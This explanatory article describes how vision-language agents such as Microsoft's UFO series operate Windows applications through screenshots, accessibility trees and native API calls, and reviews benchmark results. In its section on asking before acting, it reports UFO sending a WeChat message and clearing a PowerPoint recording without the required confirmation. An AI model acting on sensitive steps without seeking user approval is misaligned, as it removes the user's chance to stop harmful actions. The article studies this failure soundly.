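# How Vision-Language Agents Find and Operate Controls in Windows Applications, and Where They Fail

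## What a Windows agent sees and what it can do

A Windows GUI agent is a program that operates ordinary Windows software in response to a request in plain language. GUI stands for graphical user interface, meaning the windows, menus and buttons that a person works with a mouse and keyboard. A control is any single item a user can operate, such as a button, text field, tab or menu item. The agent is built around a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. The model outputs a command such as "click element 14", and the software around it, called the harness, performs the click and sends back a screenshot of the result.

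Microsoft's UFO (2024) was one of the earliest agents of this kind for Windows. *UFO²* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which describes UFO's successor, reports that early systems like UFO could use a general-purpose model, GPT-4V at the time, to turn a request into a series of clicks and keystrokes without a hand-written script.

### The loop of observing, reasoning and acting

The agent works in a loop. At each step, the harness collects an observation, the model reasons about it and chooses an action, and the harness carries the action out. *Windows AgentArena* (Bonatti, Zhao et al., 2024) models this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard formalism for decisions under incomplete information. At step *t*, the machine is in a state *s*ₜ. The agent receives an observation *o*ₜ, which covers only part of that state (a screenshot of a text editor reveals little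 about the files on the disk), and outputs an action *a*ₜ. The action moves the machine to a new state *s*ₜ₊₁, which yields a new observation *o*ₜ₊₁. The loop ends when the agent outputs DONE or FAIL, or runs out of steps.

One of the tasks that Bonatti and colleagues set their agents is to open Notepad, create a file named "draft.txt", type "This is a draft." and save the file to the Documents folder. If nothing goes wrong, a run looks roughly like this:

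1. The screenshot shows the desktop. The model puts out a command to open Notepad.
2. Notepad is now the foreground window, with an empty text area. The model puts out a command to type the sentence there.
3. The sentence is on the screen, but no file exists yet. The model calls for Ctrl+S.
4. A "Save as" window has opened on top, with a list of folders, a field for the file name, and buttons for Save and Cancel. The model picks the file name field and supplies the path to the Documents folder, ending in draft.txt.
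5. The path is in the field. The model picks the Save button.
6. The "Save as" window has gone and Notepad's title bar carries the new name. The model puts out DONE.

An agent also has to stop when the task is complete. Thota (2026) had a model write text in Notepad using *LUMOS*, a prototype that gives the model text records of the interface instead of pictures. Thota concluded that "stopping is an action", because without an explicit command to finish, a model may keep revising, retyping or appending. Bonatti and colleagues' agent, Navi, receives the previous screenshot along with the current one, partly so that it can tell whether the task is complete. Its prompt also limits it to one action per step and requires it to verify each time that it is still on track.

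If a file named draft.txt already exists, step 5 opens an unplanned window asking whether to replace it. An agent gets a new observation that includes the question and can respond. Robotic process automation (RPA), the older way of automating desktop work, is much less able to adapt. RPA products such as UiPath and Microsoft Power Automate record and replay mouse movements and keystrokes, or follow prewritten rules, and they find their targets by surface cues such as a region of pixels or a window title. Zhang and colleagues point out that a reordered button or a relabelled menu can break such a script silently, so that it keeps running and clicks whatever is now in the old spot. Someone then has to repair the script by hand.

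RPA is still useful. Thota lists it as reliable for fixed workflows, and that seems right. For the same invoice form every Friday, in software that never changes, a working script is predictable and inexpensive to run, while an agent calls a model repeatedly and can choose wrongly each time. Agents have the advantage when nobody has scripted the task or when the interface has changed since the script was written.

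### Three sources of information about a program

The observation in the loop can draw on three quite different sources.

The most obvious source of information is a screenshot. Navi's screenshots are 1440 by 900, or about 1.3 million pixels. A screenshot shows everything a user could see in any program, and some agents, such as OpenAI's Operator, work from screenshots alone. But the Save button in a screenshot is just a patch of pixels, so the model has to recognise it as a button, read its label and estimate where its centre is. Zhang and colleagues call such input noisy and redundant, and Thota also points to the computation needed to process images and the uncertainty of the coordinates. Both built systems that rely more on a different source, so they have some interest in criticising screenshots, but the extra work for the model is real.

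That source is UI Automation (UIA), the Windows accessibility interface through which programs report their controls to other programs. Microsoft's *UI Automation Overview* lists its purposes as supporting screen readers, which describe the interface to people who cannot see it, and automated test scripts. In UIA, a *provider* is software that describes a control and responds to commands for it, and a *client* is any program that requests those descriptions or sends those commands. A GUI agent is a new kind of client, one that Microsoft did not build UIA to serve.

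The client gets an accessibility tree, a nested list of windows and controls. The desktop is the root, the application windows are its children, and below them are menus, toolbars, buttons and list boxes, which may contain items of their own. The tree can contain thousands of elements, so clients seldom retrieve all of it. According to Microsoft's *UI Automation Tree Overview*, Windows builds parts of the tree when a client needs them, and the structure changes as elements appear, move or vanish. For example, a tree that an agent read before pressing Ctrl+S doesn't include the "Save as" window that opens afterwards.

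Clients can also filter the tree. Microsoft provides three standard views:

- The raw view contains every element and follows the program's internal structure closely.
- The control view leaves out items that serve only layout or decoration, and comes close to the interface as a user perceives it.
- The content view keeps only the items that convey actual information, such as the values in a drop-down list.

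The control view is the natural starting point for an agent that needs to press controls. However, Bonatti and colleagues found that querying the tree could take from a few seconds to several minutes, depending on how complex the screen was.

The remaining source bypasses the visible interface. Some applications offer their own programming interfaces, on Windows often through the Component Object Model (COM). Microsoft's *The Component Object Model* defines COM as a binary standard that lets software objects interact across programs and programming languages. In the examples from Microsoft's *Understanding automation*, a spreadsheet program can expose a worksheet, chart or cell as an object, and a word processor can expose a document, paragraph or sentence. Another program can then read the object's properties or call its functions. With one such command, called a native API call, an agent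 can save a Word document under a new name without opening a dialog. Microsoft's *_Document.SaveAs2 Method* describes the function, some of whose arguments correspond to options in the "Save As" window.

Many programs have no interface for direct calls, and where one exists, somebody has to connect it to the agent. Zhang and colleagues did so for three office applications in their experiments and used ordinary clicks and keystrokes elsewhere. Thota objects that direct calls bypass the visible interface. LUMOS gives priority to actions that a user could have taken, and asks for confirmation before risky ones such as sending an email. An agent that formats two hundred cells in one call is faster than one that clicks through them, but it gives the user less to watch and interrupt.

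### What one node of the tree contains

Bonatti and colleagues show a fragment of a real UIA tree, which they extracted with a Python library. One of its nodes is the small OneDrive icon at the right end of the Windows taskbar. The table lists that node's values next to the standard UIA fields, which Microsoft defines in *Automation Element Property Identifiers*.

| Field | What it holds | Value for the OneDrive icon |
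|---|---|---|
| Name | A text label, normally the same as the one on screen | "OneDrive - Personal", followed by "Not signed in" |
| ControlType | The kind of control | Button |
| BoundingRectangle | The screen rectangle that encloses the control | Top-left corner at (1250, 852), 32 pixels wide and 48 high |
| IsEnabled | Whether the user can interact with it | True |
| IsOffscreen | Whether it is scrolled or collapsed out of view | False (the fragment lists it as visible) |

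This record is convenient for an agent. Thota shows a similar one for Notepad's text area, which lists a role, a name, the current text and a rectangle under the identifier A2. The model outputs an action (type text), a target (A2) and the text to type, so it never has to estimate a coordinate.

These fields are read-only. To change something, a client must use a control pattern, which is a set of functions for one aspect of a control's behaviour. Microsoft's *UI Automation Control Patterns Overview* lists more than thirty. Invoke is for controls a user can press, such as buttons. Toggle is for check boxes, ExpandCollapse for menus that open and close, and Scroll for anything with a scroll bar. Value is for controls that hold a value but have no fixed range, such as a date picker. In the Notepad example, a client could find the Save button and call its Invoke function without moving the mouse.

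Controls of the same type can support different patterns. Microsoft's *Control Types and Their Supported Control Patterns* lists Toggle as required for check boxes, but it lists no pattern as required for all buttons; Invoke, Toggle, ExpandCollapse and Value are all conditional. A menu item may open a submenu, run a command or switch a setting, and its patterns depend on which of these it does. A control's patterns can also change while the program runs. For example, a multiline text box supports Scroll only while it holds more text than fits. An agent therefore has to check which patterns a control supports at the moment of use.

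Windows gets all this information from code called providers, not by analysing the screen. According to Microsoft's *UI Automation Providers Overview*, Microsoft supplies providers for the standard controls in its own toolkits (Win32, Windows Forms and Windows Presentation Foundation), so an ordinary button gets a proper node without extra work from the developer. A developer who draws a custom control has to write a provider for it. Without one, the control is "largely opaque" to UIA, which can supply only basics such as its location.

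A node can also be present but misleading. If a provider omits the name, the client gets an empty string. In the fragment from Bonatti and colleagues, for example, the OneDrive button contains an image node with no name. IsEnabled is false by default, so if a provider neglects to set it, a working button appears disabled, and an agent that filters out disabled controls would discard it. The node's rectangle may include points where a click does nothing. IsOffscreen doesn't account for other windows, so a Save button hidden behind a browser still counts as on screen. These last two behaviors comply with the specification, but they can mislead a client that assumes the fields mean more than Microsoft specified.

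### Detection, grounding, execution and planning

When an agent fails to save the file, the cause may lie in any of four operations, and research papers often blur them.

*Control detection* means listing the controls on the screen before the agent chooses one. Bonatti and colleagues describe a case where this failed. An agent trying to increase a font size correctly recognised several times that it needed to move a slider to the right, but it could not do so because the slider was not on the list of controls it could manipulate.

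*Grounding* means linking an intention to one particular control or screen position. In another run from the same paper, the controls were on the list and numbered on the screenshot. The agent wrote that it would move to the red colour but gave the number 59, which belonged to yellow.

*Execution* is the part in which the harness delivers the click, the keystrokes or the native API call to the chosen target. It can fail even when the agent has chosen the right target, because keystrokes go to whichever control has the focus. Thota's harness guards against one such error, in which text goes into a leftover web page field after the agent has opened Windows Search.

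*Planning* is deciding which steps a task needs, what order to do them in, and when to stop. If a model is asked to write a short, three-paragraph essay about AI and instead types the request itself into Notepad, it has planned wrongly, even though it found the right control and typed into it correctly.

Published labels do not always match these distinctions. Zhang and colleagues call OmniParser-v2, a program that lists the interactive elements in a screenshot, a "grounding model", although listing elements is detection. Their category of "execution errors" also includes picking the wrong control, which is a grounding failure. Comparing error counts between papers therefore requires checking what each category includes.

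### How the benchmarks test an agent

Most of the evidence on UFO² and its rivals comes from two benchmarks that use live machines instead of recorded screens. Windows Agent Arena (WAA), from Bonatti and colleagues, has 154 tasks on a Windows 11 virtual machine, about two thirds of them adapted from OSWorld, an earlier and mostly Linux-based benchmark. Each task is a small file with an instruction, a set-up procedure and a check. One task is to make the VLC media player store its recordings on the Desktop. A script launches VLC, the agent takes over, and when the agent stops, another script checks whether the folder in VLC's configuration file matches the path of the Desktop. The agent may use menus, shortcuts or any other method. Most checks are pass or fail, though some give partial credit, for example for an image that resembles the reference image. A few tasks are deliberately impossible,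 and the correct answer to those is FAIL. OSWorld-W works in the same way, with 49 Windows tasks from OSWorld, mostly on Microsoft Office, each with its own hand-written checking script. Because the scripts check only the end state, a score of zero doesn't show whether detection, grounding, execution or planning was at fault, and Zhang and colleagues had to review their basic agent's failed runs by hand to find out.

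## How UFO divides a request among agents

Many everyday requests need more than one program. To email a colleague the action items from a meeting note, an agent has to read the note in a word processor and then write the message in a mail program. UFO handles such requests with two agents. The HostAgent chooses the application, and the AppAgent operates its controls. Zhang and colleagues released the design in February 2024 and described the approach as "divide-and-conquer" in the version published in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

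Both agents ran on GPT-4V. They count as two agents because the harness gives each its own prompt, view of the screen and set of permitted outputs.

### What each agent receives and returns

The HostAgent receives the user's request, a screenshot of the whole desktop, the names and types of the open applications, a memory of earlier steps, and a few written examples. It returns a description of the screen, its reasoning, its chosen application, a coarse plan for the whole request, a comment for the user, and a status code. In this first version, it can choose only among applications that are already open.

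The AppAgent receives the same request and memory, but it sees only the chosen application. It gets three screenshots: the previous one with the last control outlined in red, a clean one of the current window, and a copy with a number on each control. It also gets the names and types of the enabled controls. It returns a judgement on whether the last action worked, the control it has chosen, the function to apply to it (such as Click or SetText), a detailed plan for the next steps and a status code.

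The status code determines what the harness does next.

| Status | Returned by | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| CONTINUE | Both agents | The harness carries out the choice and takes a new observation |
| FINISH | Both agents | The request is complete, and the user can make a follow-up request |
| PENDING | AppAgent | The harness asks the user to confirm the action |
| SCREENSHOT | AppAgent | The harness takes a new screenshot with fewer numbered controls |
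| APP_SELECTION | AppAgent | The HostAgent takes over and picks the next application |

There was no code for failure, so an AppAgent had no proper way to report that a program had crashed. UFO also divided the request more loosely than the phrase "divide-and-conquer" suggests. The AppAgent received the user's whole request along with the HostAgent's plan, and had to work out which part belonged to the current window. It could also depart from the plan. If the plan called for a "New Email" button that was not on the screen, the AppAgent could first go to the page that had it.

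The memory is a text record of earlier thoughts, comments, actions and results. It helps the model avoid repeating an action that has already failed, and it carries information from one application to another. Two of the AppAgent's functions add to this record. GetText copies the text from a control, and Summary has the model write a description of what a window shows.

### One email, three applications

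Zhang and colleagues follow a request from a user called Zac. He wants UFO to find all the action items in a Word meeting note, add a detailed description of a diagram in an image file, and email both to his team leader, Hidan, for review. Given the status codes above, the run goes roughly like this:

1. The HostAgent looks at the desktop and the list of applications, picks Word and writes an overall plan.
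2. The AppAgent applies GetText to the document. The text goes into memory, and the AppAgent returns APP_SELECTION.
3. The HostAgent picks Photos. The AppAgent describes the diagram in words, the description goes into memory, and control returns to the HostAgent.
4. The HostAgent picks Outlook. The AppAgent clicks "New Email" and fills in the recipient, the subject and the body, using both entries from memory.
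5. The next action would be to click Send. The AppAgent returns PENDING, and the harness asks Zac to confirm.
6. Zac agrees, the email goes out, and the AppAgent returns FINISH.

UFO needed ten steps. The email lists four people with their tasks and deadlines, and then describes the four parts of the diagram.

The AppAgent in Outlook had only a text description of the diagram. If GPT-4V had misread an arrow in Photos, the mistake would have carried over into the email, and Zac's confirmation would have been the last chance to catch it.

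This was one of five requests in the 2024 test that spanned several applications, and UFO completed four. In the fifth, it had to study a diagram in a PDF, download the most similar paper it could find and send that paper over the messaging program WeChat. Only a quarter of its steps were correct. Zhang and colleagues ran each request three times and kept the run with the highest share of correct steps, so these are best-case figures. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 completed none of the five, but they couldn't see the screen and gave instructions to a person who did the clicking, so the comparison doesn't show whether two agents are better than one.

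### What UFO² changed

Zhang and colleagues' UFO² kept the two roles but divided them more strictly. The HostAgent breaks a request into subtasks and records which ones depend on which. If a subtask needs a program that isn't running, the HostAgent starts it. It then creates an AppAgent for that application and sends it the subtask with advice. The HostAgent can also ask the user questions when a request is ambiguous, and Microsoft's *HostAgent* documentation lists a separate output field for these questions.

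A finite-state controller now governs each agent. It is ordinary code that is always in one of a fixed list of states and allows only certain moves between them. The HostAgent's states in the 2025 paper are CONTINUE, ASSIGN (start an AppAgent), PENDING, FINISH and FAIL. The AppAgent has the same states except ASSIGN. The FAIL state means that a crash in Excel ends only one subtask, and the HostAgent can try to recover or stop the run in an orderly way. Microsoft's *HostAgent State Machine* now lists seven states, including ERROR for system faults and CONFIRM, and describes transitions as driven by both the model's decisions and system events. The controller keeps the run orderly but doesn't improve the model's judgement, so if an AppAgent returns FINISH after saving the wrong file, the HostAgent may well move on to the next subtask.

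Two stores replaced the old memory. Each agent keeps a private log of its own actions and reasoning, and posts results that other agents need to a shared *blackboard*. Every agent can read the blackboard, and agents add new entries without erasing old ones. For example, one AppAgent can post figures from a spreadsheet, and another can copy them into a web form.

UFO² also added a store of knowledge about each application, which has two main parts:

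- Help documents, which the system keeps as pairs of a described task and instructions for doing it.
- Past runs. A summarising program goes through the logs later and turns successful runs into step-by-step examples.

When an AppAgent receives a subtask, the harness searches both sources for similar entries and adds them to the prompt. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets the agent use new information without retraining the model. The project overview by Zhang and colleagues lists Bing web search as a further source.

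The separate desktop is the change a user would notice most. UFO² needed a model call for most steps, at around ten seconds each, and a complex task took one or two minutes. An agent that took over the mouse and keyboard for that long would interrupt the user's work. UFO² instead opens a second Windows session on the same computer and shows it in a movable window, which Zhang and colleagues call Picture-in-Picture. It uses Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a distant computer, but connects the machine to itself (a "loopback"). The two sessions have separate queues for mouse and keyboard input, so the agent can fill in a spreadsheet while the user writes an email. A private channel between the sessions carries task assignments, progress reports and cancellations.

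This window keeps the agent's clicks and keystrokes out of the user's session. But programs in the second session run with the user's own identity, credentials and settings, so an agent that deletes a file there deletes the user's real file. Zhang and colleagues call the window a sandbox, which slightly overstates how isolated it is.

### How much the structure helps

UFO² can use another company's agent as an AppAgent. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing all of UFO²'s own AppAgents with OpenAI's Operator. The HostAgent split each request and sent the parts to Operator, which worked from screenshots as usual. On WAA, the combination completed 40 of 154 tasks (26.0%), compared with 32 (20.8%) for Operator alone.

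This is the best evidence that the structure helps, because the agent doing the clicking stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues offer three reasons for the gain: Operator got clearer subtasks, received tips from the HostAgent, and saw only the selected application's window instead of the whole desktop. The experiment changed all three at once, and cropping the screenshot doesn't require a second agent, so some of the gain may have little to do with dividing the request. The gain is also small relative to the likely noise. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is nearly five percentage points, about as large as the difference itself. The true error is probably smaller because both systems attempted the same tasks, but eight extra tasks are still weak evidence.

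Requests that span several applications ought to benefit most from a HostAgent. OSWorld-W has 22 of them. UFO² completed two, whether it ran on GPT-4o or on OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and so did a stripped-down version without native API calls or the knowledge store. Operator by itself and the original UFO each completed one, while three other agents, including Navi, completed none. Splitting a request into subtasks did not solve the hard part of these tasks in early 2025.

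Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of the knowledge store separately, comparing UFO² without added knowledge to UFO² with either help documents or past runs.

| Knowledge added | Model | WAA success | OSWorld-W success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4o | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Help documents | GPT-4o | 26.6% | 26.5% |
| Past runs | GPT-4o | 26.6% | 24.5% |
| None | o1 | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Help documents | o1 | 27.9% | 28.5% |
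| Past runs | o1 | 20.8% | 26.5% |

The help documents raised every score, but Zhang and colleagues wrote all 34 of them specifically for the benchmark tasks, with precise step-by-step instructions. A real user manual is seldom that close to the task, so these rows show what an agent can gain from something like an answer sheet. Even then, the gain on WAA was only four or five tasks. Instructions can correct a bad plan, but they don't help when the necessary button is missing from the agent's list of controls, which was the more common problem on WAA.

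Past runs are a fairer test because the system produced the examples itself, but the results are mixed. With o1, success on WAA fell by 4.5 percentage points, or seven tasks, although Zhang and colleagues write that o1 improved on both benchmarks. Some tasks that had failed because of poor planning succeeded with the examples, so a larger number that o1 had previously completed must have failed. The model may have copied unsuitable steps from examples that were only superficially similar. Some examples may also have come from failed runs, since a model judges which runs succeeded and can be wrong.

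All of these figures come from models current in early 2025. A stronger model may need less help splitting up a request, or it may use that help better.

### UFO³ spreads the work over several devices

UFO³ (November 2025) applies the same idea to a group of computers. A new agent, ConstellationAgent, turns a request into a graph of subtasks and their dependencies, and assigns each subtask to a device. The graph is directed and has no cycles, so no subtask can wait for itself. A dependency can require that an earlier subtask has ended, that it has succeeded, or that some other condition holds. A scheduler sends each subtask to its device as soon as its conditions are met, and subtasks that don't depend on each other run at the same time.

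In one UFO³ example, a user asks for all warnings and errors from a group of Linux servers to be put in an Excel sheet and emailed to an engineer. Three subtasks collect the logs in parallel. When they are done, a Windows machine fills in the sheet and then sends the email. The Windows machine runs its own HostAgent and AppAgents, so UFO³ adds a level on top of UFO² and leaves the work inside Windows mostly unchanged.

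The ConstellationAgent edits the graph as results come in. During an edit, the scheduler stops assigning new subtasks so that no device starts work from an outdated plan. In the tests, the agent made about six changes per request, mostly rewriting the description of a later subtask to include results from an earlier one. These rewrites pass information between subtasks, as memory did for Zac's email, and they too can carry only text. Some tasks failed because they required moving a file from one machine to another.

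Zhang and colleagues tested UFO³ on their own benchmark, NebulaBench, which has 55 tasks. Five volunteers proposed the requests, and the people who wrote them judged the results. The tests used one Windows 11 desktop and four Linux machines, and every agent ran on a GPT-5 chat model from October 2025. UFO³ completed 70.9% of the tasks and 83.3% of the subtasks. The task rate is lower because one failed subtask can make a whole task fail.

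These results are difficult to compare with anything because Zhang and colleagues ran no other system on the benchmark, arguing that none could coordinate Linux and Windows machines in this way. They could have tried a simpler design of their own, such as one agent that works through the devices in turn. They report that UFO³ was 31% faster than working sequentially, but they didn't run a sequential version. Instead, they added the time spent on planning and on all the subtasks (352.5 seconds on average) and compared the sum with the measured time from start to finish (243.7 seconds). This is a reasonable estimate of the time saved by overlapping the work, but it doesn't show whether the graph made the agent more accurate.

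The benchmark also provides little evidence about how well agents operate Windows programs, because four of the five machines ran Linux, where an agent can type commands and read the output. Zhang and colleagues found that tasks on the Windows machine succeeded less often, which they attribute to its dependence on graphical interfaces. They describe a "weakest-link effect", in which one unreliable device agent causes the whole request to fail.

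The UFO³ paper tests recovery from failure on a single request, to run a script on three Linux machines and report the times in Notepad. When one machine went offline briefly, UFO³ retried and finished. When it stayed offline, UFO³ reported the other two results and noted the failure. When all three were offline, it stopped and reported failure without inventing any times.

The project was still active in 2026. DEV.co, which lists data about open-source software, gives the latest release as version 3.0.7, dated 12 June 2026, and reports about 9,300 GitHub stars and 75 open issues. On its *Releases* page, Microsoft lists UFO² as in long-term support and recommends it for Windows-only automation. Active development has moved to the multi-device part of the project.

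### Asking before acting

UFO's main protection against serious mistakes is to pause before certain actions, as it did before sending Zac's email. Zhang and colleagues list actions that should trigger a pause: sending a message, deleting or changing files, closing a window, using the camera or microphone, installing or removing software, and retrieving passwords or browser history. The list is not exhaustive, and the model determines whether each action requires a pause.

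In the 2024 test, UFO asked for confirmation in 12 of the 14 requests that called for it (85.7%). The sample is so small that a 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 96%. The two misses were a request to clear the recording from a PowerPoint slide and a request to send a smiley to whichever WeChat conversation was open. UFO completed both before the user had a chance to object. Messages sent to the wrong person are often more harmful than a smiley.

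The result also depends on which requests Zhang and colleagues labelled as sensitive. They did not label a request to "like" a named person's post or one to install an extension in a code editor, although their own list of sensitive actions includes installing software. They also did not count unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would have scored 100%.

A bigger gap is that the same model picks the action and decides whether it is dangerous. This can work when the user has asked for something risky and the model understands what it is about to do, but it is much less reliable when the model selects the wrong control by mistake. If the model means to press "Archive" but gives the number of the "Delete" button, it has no reason to return PENDING. Navi once made a similar mistake, giving the number for yellow while writing about red. The 2024 test covered requests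 that were sensitive from the start, so it provides little evidence about accidents during harmless ones.

UFO² kept the confirmation mechanism and lets users and administrators adjust its criteria by editing the prompt. Microsoft's *AppAgent State Machine* now lists a separate CONFIRM state for safety questions, while PENDING covers other waits for user input. Zhang and colleagues evaluated UFO² on success rates, number of steps and speed, and did not repeat the confirmation test.

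### A machine of the agent's own

Since no confirmation step will catch everything, it makes sense to limit what an agent can reach. Microsoft's commercial products have moved in this direction. In November 2025, Microsoft announced a preview of an "agent workspace" in Windows, meant to help agents operate safely on a user's device and in the cloud (Microsoft, 2025).

Windows 365 for Agents runs the agent on a separate computer called a Cloud PC, a Windows desktop in a data centre that people normally use over the internet. In the Microsoft blog post *Unlocking Secure Agentic Productivity with Windows 365 for Agents*, Mukherjee (2026) explains that agents need access to companies' applications as well as to programming interfaces. The service became generally available in the week of 1 June 2026. According to Microsoft (2026), an agent checks out a managed Cloud PC, signs in and completes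 its task there, while the company controls the agent's permissions through a product called Agent 365.

Microsoft's *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026), a post of 17 November, describes the current state of the service. Builders can already give a Cloud PC to agents that they make in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. A preview for Foundry, its platform for developers, is due early in 2027. Two other additions are at the trial stage:

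- Agents can use applications on a company's own premises, including old ones that nobody has modernised yet. They sign in with identities of their own.
- Some customers can get Cloud PCs that persist between tasks, for processes that run over a long time.

The agent's separate identity is the main difference from UFO²'s second desktop, where the agent had all the user's access. A company can now give an agent access to the invoicing program but not the payroll files, so a wrong click can't affect those files. A wrong click can still do damage in the invoicing program, because the agent needs permission to make changes there to do its work. Microsoft's post includes praise from customers but no figures on how often agents complete their tasks or make mistakes on these machines.

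## Choosing a control from the accessibility tree

Once an AppAgent has its window, it has to turn an intention such as "open the Info page" into an action on one control. In the original UFO of 2024, the harness took the controls from the accessibility tree and drew a number on each, and the model chose a control by answering with its number.

Choosing a control from the accessibility tree is attractive because the model never has to estimate a coordinate. *SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark of tasks in Salesforce's business software, describes a run in which an agent noticed an "Edit" button at step 27, clicked in the wrong place, and got the coordinate right only at step 34. With a tool that lists a page's elements, the model only has to give the identifier of the one it wants to use.

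### From the tree to numbered boxes

Zhang and colleagues built the method on pywinauto, a Python package for inspecting and operating Windows programs, which gets its information from UIA. Each step works like this:

1. The harness uses pywinauto to list the controls in the application's window. In Microsoft's *UIA Control Detection*, which documents UFO's code, the record for each control includes its type, name, class, the four edges of its rectangle, and whether it is ticked or selected.
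2. The harness drops controls that are hidden or disabled, and every control whose type is not on a list of ten.
3. It numbers the remaining controls and draws each number in a small box on a copy of the screenshot, with a different colour for each type. This technique, Set-of-Mark, dates from 2023.
4. The model receives the AppAgent's usual three screenshots (previous, clean and annotated) and the text list of controls.
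5. The model returns the number and name of one control, plus a function to apply to it.
6. The harness looks up the control behind the number and applies the function.

The previous screenshot helps the model judge whether its last action worked. The annotated copy shows where each number belongs on the screen. The model also needs the clean copy because the boxes cover part of what they mark.

The function has to suit the control. Click can be left or right, and single or double. SetText works on a text field but not on a button. Scroll brings hidden content into view.

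### Two filters

UIA can return hundreds of controls for a single window. If the harness marked them all, the boxes would hide much of the screen, and the model would have to choose from a long list. UFO's fixed filter therefore keeps only these types: Button, Edit (a text field), TabItem, Document, ListItem, MenuItem, TreeItem (an entry in an expandable list, such as a folder tree), ComboBox (a text field with a drop-down list), Hyperlink and ScrollBar.

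Zhang and colleagues write that these ten types cover the majority of relevant controls and that users can extend the list. Microsoft defines many others, including Header, Image, DataItem (for entries in a data table), and separate types for check boxes and sliders. UFO therefore would not number a slider like the one Navi failed on either, even if its developer had described it well.

Leaving out Custom is especially a problem. Microsoft's *UI Automation Control Types Overview* says developers should declare a control as Custom if it does not meet the specification for a standard type, and describe it fully through its properties and patterns. If a developer follows this advice for a colour wheel, UFO's filter removes the node even though it is usable.

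The second filter is optional. If the marks clutter the screenshot, the model can trigger this filter by returning the status SCREENSHOT with a shorter list of controls that look relevant. The harness then takes a new screenshot and marks only those controls. This requires an extra model call, and the model has to draw up the shortlist from the cluttered screenshot, though the text list helps. The second filter can't restore a control that the fixed filter has removed. Zhang and colleagues report no figures on how often the model used this option or whether it helped.

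### One step in PowerPoint

Zhang and colleagues asked UFO to remove all the notes from a presentation without going through the slides one by one. UFO did this in eight steps, using a feature that many PowerPoint users never find. It opened the File tab, then Info, "Check for Issues" and "Inspect Document", and scrolled down to the button that removes all notes.

Suppose that the Info page has just opened. The following list is invented, and shortened, but a real one would look much like it.

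| Number | Type | Name | Rectangle (left, top, right, bottom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Button | Back | 12, 40, 52, 80 |
| 2 | ListItem | Home | 0, 96, 150, 136 |
| 5 | ListItem | Info | 0, 216, 150, 256 |
| 14 | MenuItem | Protect Presentation | 190, 210, 280, 300 |
| 15 | MenuItem | Check for Issues | 190, 320, 280, 410 |
| 16 | MenuItem | Manage Presentation | 190, 430, 280, 520 |
| 17 | Hyperlink | Show All Properties | 860, 640, 990, 660 |

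The model needs the numbers, types and names. The harness needs the rectangles, to draw the boxes and to find the control again.

The previous screenshot has a red outline around "Info", and the clean one shows the Info page, so the last click worked. The model now needs a way to find the notes, but none of the listed control names refers to them. In PowerPoint, the text beside "Check for Issues" describes what the file contains. Plain text is not one of the ten control types on the list, so the model can read this description only in the screenshot.

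The model returns number 15, the name "Check for Issues", a left click, the status CONTINUE, and a plan in which "Inspect Document" comes next. The harness clicks the control, a menu opens, and the process starts again with a newly numbered list. Number 15 may now refer to a different control, so a number is valid only for the screenshot it came with.

The Document Inspector opens next, with check boxes for the kinds of content to look for. UFO didn't need to change them. If it had, they would have had no numbers, because the fixed filter removes check boxes.

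### Giving the model the tree as text

A simpler method leaves out the numbered boxes and puts the tree into the prompt as text. The harness flattens the nested tree into a list with one line per element, giving its type, name, text, position and size. The model uses this list to choose where to click.

*A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues, 2026) describes five problems with this format. Long passages of text, invisible elements, and single elements listed under several types mostly waste space or cause confusion. A fourth problem is that the model may calculate click coordinates from an element's position and size when it doesn't need to.

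The fifth problem is dialogs, which often block the window behind them until the user responds. The flattened tree lists a dialog's buttons alongside the background controls and doesn't show that the background controls are blocked. In one example from Takeshita and colleagues, a privacy consent dialog covers a flight booking page. An agent given the tree as text kept trying to use the booking form behind the dialog. An agent given only screenshots recognised the dialog but clicked in the wrong places until it ran out of steps.

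A11y-Compressor compares each list of elements with the one from the step before. If enough of the old elements are still in place, it treats any new ones as possible parts of a dialog. It adds points for types such as "dialog" or "menu" and for names such as "OK" or "Cancel". If the total is high enough, it lists the new elements separately from the background. On the first screen, where it has no earlier list to compare, it looks for words like "cookie" and "accept". With this version of the tree, the agent set the switches in the consent dialog, confirmed, and went on with the booking.

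Takeshita and colleagues tested the whole program, which also merges duplicates and groups elements by screen region, on 358 OSWorld tasks with Qwen3-VL-32B. They counted a task as a success if either of two attempts worked. The success rate was 7.0% with screenshots alone, 15.6% with the flattened tree and 20.7% with the compressed tree. The model completed 18 more tasks with the compressed tree than with the flattened one, using 22% as much input text.

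Used alone, the dialog detector lowered the success rate to 13.4%, because agents got past the dialogs and then often failed later. The rules are partly specific to the applications in OSWorld, and Takeshita and colleagues did not test them on Windows.

The best evidence directly comparing text with numbered boxes comes from a web test by Bonatti and colleagues. They gave GPT-4o tasks from Mind2Web, a benchmark of recorded browsing, and used each page's own structure in place of the accessibility tree. The model chose the right element 26.3% of the time when it received the structure as text, and 38.7% of the time when the harness used the same structure to draw numbered boxes on a screenshot. Adding a clean screenshot alongside the marked one raised this to 42.8%. These results support both of UFO's choices, though they come from a 2024 model working on web pages.

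Text has since come back into use. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a Microsoft Research interface that gives the model a compact text version of the tree, with a reference for each control. The model can also run code, and it can request a screenshot when the text isn't enough. For one window of the note-taking program Obsidian, the standard OSWorld 2.0 tree took up 30,526 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), and the new version took up 1,237. Most of this reduction must come from collecting and formatting the tree differently, since removing redundant lines shortened the new version by only about 13%.

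Wang and colleagues also tried removing parts of the agent's interface, using GPT-5.4 on 361 Linux tasks. Without the tree, the score fell from 65.6% to 62.8%. Without screenshots and mouse coordinates, it was 66.1%, well within the variation between runs. The agent could run code in every version, so the tree alone doesn't explain that score. Still, a 2026 model can evidently complete most of these tasks using a well-prepared text tree, without seeing the screen. When both options are available, however, models differ in which they use. Claude Opus 5.5 used screenshots and coordinates for 94% of its calls to the two desktop tools.

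### Navi's test of the marks

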